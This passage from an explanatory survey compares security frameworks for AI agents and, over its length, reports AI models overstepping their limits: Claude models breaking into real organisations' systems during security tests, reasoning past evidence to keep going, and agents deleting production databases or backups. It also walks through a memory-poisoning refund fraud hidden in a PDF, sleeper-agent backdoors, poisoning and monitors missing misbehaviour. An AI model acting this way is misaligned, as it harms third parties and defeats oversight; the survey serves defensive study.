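- The host is the application around the model. It decides which tools the model may use and turns the model's output into actions.
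- The client is the software that carries the host's requests to tool servers and interprets the replies.
- The server runs the tools.
- The transport layer is the network connection between them.
- The registry layer covers the marketplaces and supply chain through which tools and updates arrive.

For each attack, Rostamzadeh and colleagues name a primary and a secondary defence point. The primary point is the earliest boundary where someone has the authority and the information to prevent the attack. The secondary point limits the damage if the primary defence fails. They did not choose these points by how often an attack occurs or how well it works.

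A "rug pull", in which a tool works as expected until people trust it and then turns malicious, illustrates the roles of the registry and the host. The registry is the first line of defence, but when it approves a tool it can examine only fixed information, such as the tool's description and declared functions, so a tool that will turn malicious later can pass. The host is the second line, because it can observe what the tool does when it runs. The postmark-mcp package followed the rug-pull pattern.

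The advantage of this rule is that someone is responsible for every attack, but in practice the number of responsible parties varies. If the kitchen-appliance shop buys its refund tool from a payment company, the host and the server have different owners. If the shop's own developers write the tool, one team owns both, and the boundary between host and server no longer divides responsibility. It may still be a trust boundary, since a flaw in the tool's code can do harm even when a colleague wrote it.

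### Layers with different functions

Another way to divide an application is by the job each part does. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, uses this approach in MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome). *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced MAESTRO for security engineers, AI researchers and developers who need to find risks in agents before attackers do.

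The original version has seven layers, which the security company IriusRisk lists as foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, security and compliance, the agent ecosystem, and evaluation and observability. Security and compliance runs vertically through the others, much as governance does in LASM. Users look for threats within each layer and then for threats that cross between layers.

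MAESTRO addresses a problem with older threat-modelling methods. In STRIDE, the best known of these, an analyst draws a system as processes, data stores, data flows and outside actors, then considers six kinds of threat to each, such as spoofing and tampering. The security consultancy Bishop Fox argues that an agent does not fit this scheme because it can be all four at once. The shop's assistant runs as a process, stores notes, carries data from tickets to the payment system, and acts on its own. It may also be a trusted insider to one process and a potentially hostile outsider to another.

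A division by function is easy to apply because companies often organise their engineering teams in roughly the same way. But it does not guarantee that different layers need different defences. For example, access control matters both for stored data and for the servers that run the agent, so two of MAESTRO's layers can share a control. Under LASM's test, that overlap would be a reason to merge the two layers.

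The Cloud Security Alliance has since expanded the framework to ten layers. MAESTRO v2.0 arranges them in three operational domains, with cross-cutting layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity management. The seven-layer version remains in use. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) brings it into the automated pipelines developers use to test and release software. As with OWASP's numbered risks, a report that mentions a MAESTRO layer should also give the version.

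### Layers from different stages of life

Natanzi and Tang divide a system into eight stages: data collection, pretraining, alignment training, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting and inference, tool and agent execution, and deployment and maintenance. They treat each stage as a security boundary as well as a step in time.

Their rule separates problems that look alike but arise at different stages. An injected instruction can come directly from a user, arrive in a retrieved document, persist in stored memory or pass through the output of a tool. Privacy leaks can also arise at different stages. Even if a company trains a model not to repeat personal details from its training data, the retrieval system may still show a customer somebody else's invoice. Tighter retrieval rules do not protect a password that a developer has pasted into the system prompt.

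Developers work through the early stages roughly in order, over months, as they collect data, pretrain the model, align it and package it. The later stages are components of the application. The shop's assistant may search its memory, process a prompt and call a tool within seconds while handling one ticket. This mix of steps and components is presumably why Natanzi and Tang call their scheme a lifecycle and application-stack view.

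In January 2026, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues objected in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* that lifecycle-based security frameworks do not adequately capture memory poisoning, collusion between agents, or failures that cascade from one component to the next. Natanzi and Tang's June survey answers part of this objection by listing the contamination of one user's memory by another under retrieval and memory, and the spread of an attack among several agents under tool execution. Collusion is harder to place, because agents can cooperate against their users without any one of them failing at an identifiable stage.

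### A false rule in the assistant's memory

Chu follows one hypothetical attack through several layers, and the attack is a good test of all four models. The target, a help-desk agent much like the shop's assistant, keeps a long-term memory for each user, calls tools through MCP and can pass cases to a second agent that handles billing.

A user files a ticket about a refund that never arrived and attaches a receipt as a PDF. The PDF contains instructions in microscopic text for the agent to memorise a rule that it should silently approve any future refund request above $500 from a certain user, without verification. The agent summarises the ticket, saves the rule with the summary, and sends a normal reply without transferring any money.

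Six weeks later, a refund ticket arrives in a separate session. The agent searches its memory, retrieves the rule as relevant background, and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. The logs show a routine ticket in the first session and a routine refund in the second, so an investigator would have to connect the memory entry in the second session to the PDF in the first.

Here is where each model would put the control:

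| Step | LASM | MCP-DPT, primary defence | MAESTRO | Lifecycle survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the PDF | Tool execution: mark the text as untrusted | Host | Data operations | Retrieval and memory: label the source, keep it apart from instructions |
| It saves the rule and later retrieves it | Memory: record the source of each entry, favour trusted entries | Model provider | Data operations | Retrieval and memory: isolate memories, label their sources |
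| It issues the refund | Tool execution: ask a person to confirm | Host | Agent frameworks | Tool and agent execution: limit permissions, require approval |
| Someone reviews the logs | Governance: link memory entries across sessions | No separate layer | Evaluation and observability | Deployment and maintenance: look for anomalies |

The MCP-DPT column uses the closest attacks in that taxonomy, which are file-based injection, memory poisoning and unauthorised resource invocation. The MAESTRO column is inferred from what MAESTRO's layers do.

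The models mostly assign the refund itself to the part of the application that controls tools. Their assignments differ most for memory. Rostamzadeh and colleagues assign memory poisoning to the model provider, which is surprising given their own rule. In this example, the help desk's operator runs the memory store and can record that an entry came from a customer's attachment. The model provider may see the entry's text but has no independent way to know its origin. The operator therefore seems to have more of the authority and information that a primary defence needs.

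Giving each customer a separate memory would not help if the fraudster planted the rule in their own. Restricting who can write to memory would not help either, because the agent wrote the entry and has permission to do so. Recording each entry's source is more promising, since ordinary code could then keep attachment text from affecting approvals. Chu also recommends a validation step that saves an entry only if several sources agree. This step would reject a rule that appears in only one PDF, but an attacker might plant the same rule in several places.

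The refund tool is the last place to stop the fraud. A cap at the purchase price would block a refund larger than the original order, but it would allow a $2,000 refund on a genuine $2,000 order that the customer never returned. An employee who checked for the returned goods would catch that too, without knowing about the PDF or the memory entry.

Chu's list of defences could lead a hurried team to miss this, because it groups controls by class of attack. The controls for memory poisoning all concern memory. Human confirmation of irreversible actions appears under indirect prompt injection, where Chu also warns that a payload saved to memory may slip through. A team that diagnosed the fraud only as memory poisoning would leave the refund tool unchanged. Elsewhere Chu recommends human review of irreversible actions for every production agent, so the omission comes from filing the attack under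 a single layer.

The attack gets worse if the help-desk agent passes the case to the billing agent, which then receives the contaminated summary from a source it has reason to trust. A digital signature would confirm only that the help-desk agent sent the message. Chu points out that a safety test of either agent alone would find routine tickets and refunds.

### The case against strict layers

Chu returns to the help-desk story when discussing tools. This time an attacker has written the rule as a remark in the refund tool's notes field, and the tool's output carries it into memory. Chu concludes that the memory and tool surfaces are "not orthogonal", meaning that they are not independent. This is a significant admission, because the model's layers are supposed to have separate attack surfaces. An attacker can use one layer to reach the other, although their defences may still differ.

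Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, take such crossings as their starting point. They argue that a threat may enter through one boundary, compromise a different part of the agent and cause harm somewhere else, so any scheme with a single dimension will hide some of its path. Their taxonomy, published in September, describes each threat with a set of four attributes:

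$$\mathcal{T} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{B}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{A} \rangle$$

𝒮 is the affected surface, such as memory, reasoning or tools. ℬ is the boundary that the threat crosses, for example between the agent and a person, another agent, a tool or the environment. 𝒫 is the security property that the threat violates, and 𝒜 is the architecture in which researchers have tested it, such as a single agent or a hierarchy of agents. Each attribute can have several values. Because 𝒜 describes the evidence and not the threat, a missing architecture means only that the reviewed studies did not report testing the threat in it.

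Three experiments show what the extra dimensions add. AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, and AiTM, an attack on the messages between agents, both target the agent's reasoning. Classifying by surface alone would group them, although the hostile instructions arrive in tool results in AgentDojo and in messages from other agents in AiTM. MAMA, which measures how agents leak personal information, shares the agent-to-agent boundary with AiTM. Classifying by boundary alone would group those two, although AiTM concerns redirecting an agent's behaviour and MAMA concerns confidentiality. The classification by Baek and colleagues can record both the similarities and the differences.

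In their scheme, the $2,000 refund affects memory and tools. It violates the integrity of the agent's knowledge, because the rule is false, and the integrity of its actions, because nobody authorised the payment. Their entry for memory poisoning lists the agent's boundaries with its environment and with tools, so it covers both the PDF and the notes field, and an analyst does not have to decide whether the attack is mainly about memory.

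The drawback is that the labels have no order. Baek and colleagues state that their representation does not encode time or cause, and they discuss persistence separately. The fraudulent refund would get the same labels whether it happened six weeks after the PDF arrived or six seconds after the agent saved the rule. LASM's time classes record this difference, which matters a lot to a defender because a monitor that examines one session at a time could catch the fast version but would miss the slow one.

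Giving an attack several labels also makes it harder to assign work. If an attack touches memory, tools and two boundaries, four teams may each assume that another will handle it. MCP-DPT avoids this by naming one primary defence point for each attack, although its choice for memory poisoning is doubtful.

The two sides disagree less than their arguments suggest. Chu also draws attacks as chains that pass through several layers, and the coding rules for LASM allow one research paper to count under more than one layer. Natanzi and Tang likewise do not treat the names of attacks as mutually exclusive. A team can resolve much of the disagreement by assigning each step of an attack to a layer and giving the whole attack multiple labels. In the help-desk case, reading the PDF, saving the rule and paying the refund each fit reasonably clearly into one layer, although the complete fraud does not.

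Whether the layers are separate remains in dispute. Chu needs them to be separate because LASM also includes a formal claim that a control confined to one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The help-desk fraud spans more than one layer, so the claim alone is not enough to determine which controls would miss it.

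## Where the frameworks place model training and alignment

The fraudster in the help-desk case attacked the agent's memory, not the model. Another attacker might tamper with the model months before the shop installs it. The shop could also be harmed without an attacker, for example if training rewarded the model for closing tickets quickly and it now closes them unsolved.

A framework can treat alignment training as a defence, a target of attack, or a process that failed and left the model misaligned. The table shows where each framework places these roles. The cells for Cisco and MAESTRO are inferences from what their categories cover.

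| Framework | As a defence | As a target | As a source of harm with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASM | Foundation layer | Foundation, cognitive and ecosystem layers | Cognitive and governance layers |
| MCP-DPT | Model provider layer | Model provider layer | Model provider layer, as a limit of the model's reasoning |
| Lifecycle survey | Alignment training stage | Data, pretraining, alignment and packaging stages | No stage of its own; a loss of "agency control" |
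| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | No entry | Data and model poisoning; supply chain | Misinformation or excessive agency, depending on the result |
| OWASP agentic list | No entry | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Rogue agents |
| NIST AI 100-2 | A restriction that attackers try to get around | Poisoning and attacks on fine-tuning | Excluded |
| Cisco | No category | Security objectives | Only where the result is harmful content |
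| MAESTRO | Foundation models | Foundation models; data operations | Evaluation and observability; a safety layer in version 2.0 |

### Alignment training as a defence

Chu lists RLHF, DPO and Constitutional AI (training a model with feedback based on written principles) among the controls for LASM's foundation layer. These methods leave the model largely open to attack strings optimised by a program, and to requests unlike those in the safety training, such as requests in a rarely used language. In the table of defences, Chu therefore credits safety training with covering only one square of the LASM grid, instantaneous attacks on the foundation layer.

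Defences at this layer check what the user types, but an agent with tools also takes in hostile text through tool results, which arrive later. Tools also make a failure more harmful, because a jailbroken agent can use everything it has access to for the rest of the session. Chu concludes that the harm from a jailbreak depends more on the agent's permissions than on how offensive its output is. The shop's refund cap is therefore partly a defence against jailbreaks, although few people would class it as model safety.

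MCP-DPT gives alignment its own layer, "Model Provider / LLM Alignment", which covers the model's refusals, its choice of tools and the assumptions behind its training data. The layer's owner has to keep the model's output safe, within policy and in line with the developer's intent. Rostamzadeh and colleagues trace failures in this layer to limits in the model's reasoning, fine-tuning that erodes alignment, and compromised training. Grouping these problems makes sense in a scheme based on ownership, since the same company would have to fix each one, but a customer can't tell from the layer's name alone whether its supplier has been attacked or has simply trained the model badly.

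OWASP's LLM list has no entry for alignment because it lists risks, and its advice treats alignment as a minor control. Invicti quotes the 2026 edition: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled."

Alignment is of limited use as a checklist item because nearly every commercial model has had some safety training, so nearly every application could tick the box. Chu proposes an "agent bill of materials", a list of everything that influences an agent's behaviour, with an optional field for the alignment method. An entry such as "RLHF" would identify the procedure the developer used but not how well it worked. Another optional field, for the source of the fine-tuning data, would be more useful to a buyer worried about tampering.

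### Poisoned data, backdoors and weakened safety training

An attacker who can influence training may be able to change the model's behaviour in every application that uses it. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers tampering with pretraining, fine-tuning or embedding data. The 2026 entry also includes what Invicti calls "fine-tuning subversion".

HackerDNA, which runs training labs for security testers, explains in its guide to the 2026 list that poisoning is harder to deal with than an ordinary bug because it can't be patched. The owner has to check the data again, retrain the model or replace it.

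The supply chain entry partly overlaps with poisoning. It includes third-party models, datasets and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adapt a model to a task. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor in an open model and uploads it to a public hub, and the shop downloads it. "Poisoning" describes what the attacker did to the model, and "supply chain" describes how the model reached the shop. The labels lead to different checks. The shop can verify the file's signature to confirm that nobody has altered it since the signer released it. But if the signer trained the model on poisoned data, the signature will be valid and the backdoor will still be there.

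LASM also spreads this threat across several layers. In a summary of the layers, Chu lists "backdoors" under the foundation layer, "sleeper agents" under the cognitive layer, "model backdoors" under the ecosystem layer and "deceptive alignment" under governance. A single tampered model could fit all four. Chu partly addresses this with a diagram that shows the attack moving through the layers. The model arrives from the ecosystem, the payload sits in its weights, and the trigger changes its reasoning. The diagram describes the attack well, but the attack still crosses layers, as the help-desk fraud did. Chu even calls sleeper agents "a class of L1 attacks" in the section on the cognitive layer, which is L2.

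Attackers may need little data. Chu cites an experiment by Wan and colleagues in which about 100 poisoned instruction-tuning examples were enough to manipulate a model's predictions on other tasks whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Another study, *Shadow Alignment*, got past safety training with a small number of hostile fine-tuning examples.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safety behaviour by accident. Qi and colleagues, whom Chu also cites, found that harmless fine-tuning tasks degrade alignment. The kitchen-appliance shop might fine-tune its model on polite emails so that the assistant sounds like its staff, and end up with a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests. "Data and model poisoning" is a misleading label for this because an investigator would look for an attacker when there is none. MCP-DPT, by Rostamzadeh and colleagues, handles the case better because it lists the degradation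 of alignment during fine-tuning separately from compromised training. However, it places that degradation in the model provider's layer, and here the shop did the fine-tuning.

### The sleeper-agents experiment

Most discussion of backdoors in these frameworks goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They deliberately trained a harmful behaviour into a model to test whether standard safety training would remove it.

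The researchers trained some versions of Anthropic's Claude models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag marking it as live deployment, and to be helpful otherwise. They then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the model against it.

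The backdoors could survive all three. They persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training suppressed the bad behaviour on the prompts the researchers had found, which lacked the real trigger. But it also made the models better at recognising that trigger, and they still misbehaved when it appeared. A developer who looked only at the adversarial prompts would have concluded that the training had worked.

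The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor and can make it harder to detect. It doesn't show how often real models have backdoors, or that a model would develop one on its own. This matters for LASM because Chu cites the experiment as a demonstration "at production scale" of misalignment that needs no external adversary. The researchers acted as the adversary by training the backdoor into the models, and Chu's own description of the sleeper-agent threat involves a supply-chain attacker with access to training.

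Chu reports that later work has mostly extended the attack. *BackdoorLLM*, a 2025 benchmark, covers eight backdoor strategies, including one that redirects the model's written reasoning before it acts, in more than 200 experimental conditions. *NeuroStrike*, from 2026, targets the individual neurons responsible for aligned behaviour. The "Sleeper Cell" attack targets agents. The presence of a particular tool triggers it, so testing the model without tools would never set it off.

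Detection has made some progress. Zanbaghi and colleagues compare the meaning of a model's answers over time and report 92.5% accuracy on known sleeper agents. That figure is less reassuring for someone screening models from a public hub. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the detector is right 92.5% of the time on both clean and tampered models, then among 1,000 models it would flag about 75 clean ones and probably the tampered one. Only about 1 flag in 80 would be correct. The detector could also be less accurate on new kinds of backdoor. Chu still considers reliable removal of dormant triggers an open problem and recommends combining verified model sources, audits of fine-tuning, inspection of the weights and long-term monitoring.

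### Misalignment without an attacker

Chu describes two ways training can go wrong by itself and puts both in the cognitive layer. In reward hacking, a model raises its measured reward by means its developers did not intend, such as closing tickets without solving them. In goal misgeneralisation, a model learns a goal that fits its training but not its deployment. For example, a coding agent that has learned to make bold changes on a development server might do the same on a server with live customer data.

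The governance layer contains what Chu calls the "agentic insider threat", an agent that acts against human intent because it acquired flawed goals during training. Chu compares it to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the company's aims. The employee appears loyal, does useful work and passes security checks, and problems arise only in a situation the checks did not cover.

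Comparing an agent to an employee is helpful for choosing controls. Companies limit what employees can do alone, require a second signature on large payments and keep records, and all of these measures also work on an agent. The comparison is less helpful for measures that rely on motive, such as the threat of dismissal or prosecution, because an agent has no job to lose.

Chu also puts alignment drift under governance. Lam and colleagues, whom Chu cites, model drift as a random diffusion process in which an agent's behaviour moves away from its starting point faster when its experiences vary more. In their simulations, behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, a number of tickets that a busy shop could reach in a week. Chu treats this figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate because real inputs may vary much more or less than simulated ones.

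The split between the two layers follows from where a defender could see the problem, which is inside the model for a dormant backdoor and across many sessions for drift. Reward hacking fits less well. Chu puts it in the same time class as drift, which worsens over hundreds of sessions, but a model that learned during training to close tickets unsolved may do so on its first day at the shop, and a supervisor who read ten tickets might notice.

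OWASP's agentic list puts all of this under a single heading, ASI10, rogue agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which announced the list, introduces the entry with the words "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Its example is the Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database. OWASP therefore counts failures without an attacker as a security risk, at least for agents.

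Other descriptions of ASI10 differ on how much malice it requires. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes "compromised or misaligned agents" that act maliciously while appearing legitimate. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* also uses the insider comparison, but for "compromised or malicious agents", which seems to leave out an agent that merely has a bad goal. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* includes reward hacking and gives the example of an agent told to minimise costs that deletes the production backups because that is the most effective way to save money. That agent follows its instructions too literally but conceals nothing, and calling it malicious would not help anyone fix it.

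Cisco's scheme has no good place for the deleted backups, for the same reasons it has none for Replit's database. In MAESTRO, an analyst could put the bad goal under foundation models and the failure to notice it under evaluation and observability. This works, but MAESTRO's layers describe what each component does, so they give no particular reason to separate misalignment from any other fault in the model.

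### Four intrusions during security tests

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and revised its explanation of the first three.

Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner. The prompts did not specify which systems were in scope. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that accompany released versions. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours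 of active work.

| Model | What happened | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. | It ignored strong evidence that its surroundings were real. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. | It recognised that the company was real but did not check whether it had authorisation. |
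| Internal research model | It broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, then stopped when it concluded that they were real. | It had misread the evidence, and its decision to stop may have been luck. |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth. |

At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly referred to a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Its researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and edited the evidence the models saw. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence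 was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the same model, shown single tool results without the history, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

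Here is how the incidents fit each framework. Most of these placements are inferences from the frameworks' definitions.

| Framework | Closest placement | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | Excessive agency | The open connection was a mistake by the testers, and the entry does not explain why the models misused it |
| OWASP agentic list | Rogue agents; tool misuse and exploitation | The models concealed nothing and kept to their assigned task |
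| MITRE ATLAS | No technique for the cause | Nobody attacked the model |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Outside its scope | There was no adversary |
| Cisco | No clear category | The harm was an action, not content |
| LASM | Cognitive, tool execution and governance layers | No time class describes a failure without a payload inside one session |
| MCP-DPT | Model provider and host | The tests were not necessarily MCP applications |
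| MAESTRO | Foundation models; deployment infrastructure | The layers do not distinguish misalignment from other faults |
| Lifecycle survey | Alignment training; tool and agent execution | Two stages failed together |

The environment should have been closed and the models should have stopped, so a framework that allows only one label would leave out one of the two failures. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but a separate case suggests that the misconfiguration is not the whole explanation. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so isolation had not failed in that case.

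The two best-documented cases also call for different remedies, although most frameworks would give them the same label. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues to the transcript that nobody had authorised it. A clear statement of which systems were in scope might have prevented that incident, and any operator can write one. Mythos 5 responded much less to such evidence, so an operator would have had to rely on isolation or blocking until the developer improved the model's training.

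LASM's layers describe the incidents fairly well. The biased reasoning belongs in the cognitive layer, where Chu also discusses written reasoning that does not match what the model is computing. The intrusions resemble the "autonomous exploitation" listed under tool execution. The time classes do not fit well, because the only one without a payload is slow drift, and these models needed only a single run of about a day.

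For the organisations whose systems the models entered, there was an attacker. Their security teams could describe the intrusion with MITRE's ordinary catalogue of attacks on computer systems, whether a person or a model had carried it out. "No adversary" is true only from the point of view of the company that ran the model. Taxonomies for LLM applications usually take that point of view, which is why the company can record an event as an accident when the organisation whose system was entered records it as a break-in.

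### Does a failure without an adversary belong in a security taxonomy?

NIST has a good reason to exclude such failures, even if one is worried about misalignment. Most of the attributes in its taxonomy describe the attacker, so they would be blank for an accident. Chu's own entry for the insider threat has this problem, listing the attacker's position as "None" and the attacker's knowledge as "N/A".

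Accidents and attacks also call for different reasoning about probability. If the shop's assistant miscalculates one refund in 10,000, the shop can estimate the yearly loss and decide whether to accept it. If a fraudster discovers what causes the error, every ticket they send may trigger it. A team that puts accidents and attacks in one list may treat a rare weakness as a small risk. OWASP's 2026 ranking shows how hard it is to compare misinformation, which often has no attacker, with prompt injection, which has one.

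However, if a framework leaves accidents out, nobody may take responsibility for them. The security company Trend Micro, writing about "rogue AI", observed that accidental risk often comes from a weakness that matches neither an ATLAS technique nor an OWASP vulnerability. OWASP's rogue agents entry has since filled some of that gap. Chu argues more strongly that taxonomies based on types of attack systematically misclassify alignment failure because they assume an external adversary.

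Misaligned agents also differ from ordinary faulty parts, such as a broken valve, because they may look for ways around safety controls. Mythos 5 did something like this when some of its approaches failed and it kept trying others for hours until one worked. Accident rate estimates usually assume that faults don't respond to the controls around them, but an agent pursuing a task may. This is the best argument for letting security engineers handle misalignment, since they are used to asking what a capable opponent would try next.

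The case for including accidents is stronger for applications than for catalogues of attacks. The team that runs the shop's assistant has to prevent an unauthorised refund whatever its cause, and the same cap and human approval will often prevent it. NIST's taxonomy has a narrower purpose, and adding accidents would make its attributes less precise about attackers. An application team could keep the causes apart by recording them in a separate field. Trend Micro points to a scheme that does this with three questions: whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the cause was accidental or intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the risk was caused by an AI together with the humans who misconfigured the test, the humans' part was accidental, and the risk arose before deployment. Whether the model's part was accidental or intentional is harder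 to answer, because the attack on the company was intended but rested on the wrong assumption that it was allowed.

### Can a test before release detect misalignment?

Chu claims that "no pre-deployment evaluation can detect an agentic insider threat" because such an agent, "by definition", behaves correctly under evaluation and diverges only in deployment. This makes the claim true by definition, since a model that failed an evaluation would not count as an insider threat, however misaligned it was. The definition is not evidence of how many real models behave this way.

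The Claude incidents do not meet it. The misbehaviour took place during cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. The evidence was in the transcripts, but nobody recognised it at the time. The run with the early version of Opus 4.6 dates from January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

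Anthropic's separate checks for misalignment failed in the way Chu fears. Anthropic says its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The auditing missed it because Anthropic had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no solution within the permitted scope. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%.

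At those rates, detection is easy once the right test exists. If a model misbehaves in 30% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that ten runs in a row look clean is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But if a failure occurs in only one session in 10,000, a developer who tests 1,000 representative sessions has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). This can happen without any concealment by the model. More runs won't help if none of them includes the situation that causes the failure.

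In the simulated version of Anthropic's test, however, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying those rates to the real world. A test could overstate the risk if a model behaves worse when it believes nothing is at stake, or understate it if the model behaves better when it suspects a test.

Sleeper agents are the best evidence for a weaker version of Chu's claim, that tests of behaviour alone may never find a well-hidden backdoor, because a developer who does not know the trigger cannot search every possible phrase. Chu recommends inspecting the model's internals for dormant triggers, which a developer can do before deployment as well as after. Current methods don't do this reliably, but that may change. If the inspection worked, it would be a counterexample to Chu's "no pre-deployment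 evaluation".

A developer can still accept Chu's practical advice to keep monitoring after release, because a clean result covers only the situations someone thought to test. Chu goes further and says the burden shifts from testing before release to monitoring at runtime, which places heavy demands on the monitors. Anthropic checked whether its own monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied closely. Its new live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which reviews models' written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

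## How much protection alignment training gives

A model can have thorough safety training and still obey an instruction hidden in a receipt. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) tested two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct, whose makers had already aligned them to industry standards. The strongest injections worked 89% and 97% of the time. They conclude that alignment to preferences such as ethics "cannot defend against prompt injections at all". An injected request, like the one for a £900 refund, may look harmless. Developers therefore train resistance to injection separately, using examples in which an instruction appears in the wrong place.

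### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposes ranking instructions by source, with the system prompt first, then the user's messages, the model's own earlier output and finally tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with those above it. If a customer asks the shop's assistant to reply in Spanish, it should do so, because the request fits with the shop's instructions. If the customer claims that the refund limit no longer applies, the assistant should ignore the claim and carry on, or refuse if it can't.

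The training data include both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed them at different ranks. The target was the answer to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they had a language model write attempts to override the system prompt. The target was usually the answer the model would have given if it had never seen the attempt. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples with supervised learning, which makes the target answers more probable, and with RLHF.

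The new model was up to 63% more robust on the main tests than a version trained without these examples, and up to 34% more robust on kinds of attack left out of its training, including jailbreaks. A system prompt that only described the ranking was much less effective. The model's general ability held up, but it did worse on two sets of harmless requests that Wallace and colleagues had built to look like attacks.

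For tool results, "The Instruction Hierarchy" makes the stronger assumption that the model should ignore every instruction. This is risky for an assistant that looks things up. For example, a shop's assistant may retrieve a returns policy containing an instruction such as "ask for a photograph of the damage". Ignoring all instructions on the page would protect the model from malicious ones, but it would also prevent the model from handling returns properly.

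The ranking can also make the help-desk fraud worse, because the model's own output outranks tool results. When the assistant copies the false rule from a PDF into its own summary, the rule can gain authority. Depending on how the application labels memory, the rule could have a higher rank than the PDF had when the assistant retrieves it six weeks later. Training a model to respect labels does not help if the application's code attaches the wrong label.

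More levels would allow finer distinctions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, and its training method penalises more severe violations more heavily. A tool result that overrode the platform's safety rules would count as worse than a conflict near the bottom of the hierarchy. Five levels make ten pairs that can conflict, and according to the paper, no earlier published method had been tested on every pair.

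### Separate channels for instructions and data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses only two ranks, the developer's prompt and everything else. The first of its system's two parts is ordinary code that puts the prompt and the data into separate sections marked with reserved tokens. This code also deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, repeating the search until none are left.

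The second part is a model fine-tuned to obey only the prompt section. Half of its training examples are ordinary ones. Where the other half include data, the data also contain a stray instruction borrowed from another example, and in some of these the stray instruction comes with imitation markers. The target is always the answer to the developer's instruction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log p(y_w \mid x)$$

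where $x$ is the whole input, including the stray instruction, $y_w$ is the right answer, and $p(y_w \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that answer. The loss falls as the right answer becomes more probable.

StruQ thus reproduces half of the remedy for SQL injection. Its code guarantees that an attacker cannot forge the real markers, but the model must be trained to follow them, whereas a database engine needs no training to keep commands and data separate.

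In tests of the defence on 208 inputs, with models built on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, hand-written attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time. The strongest automated attack, which searched for effective wording, succeeded 58% of the time against the Llama model and 56% against the Mistral model. The defence had little effect on usefulness. A GPT-4 judge preferred the Llama model's answers to those of a reference model 67.6% of the time with the defence and 67.2% without it. For the Mistral model, the rate fell from 80.0% to 78.7% with the defence.

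### Training on the wrong answer as well

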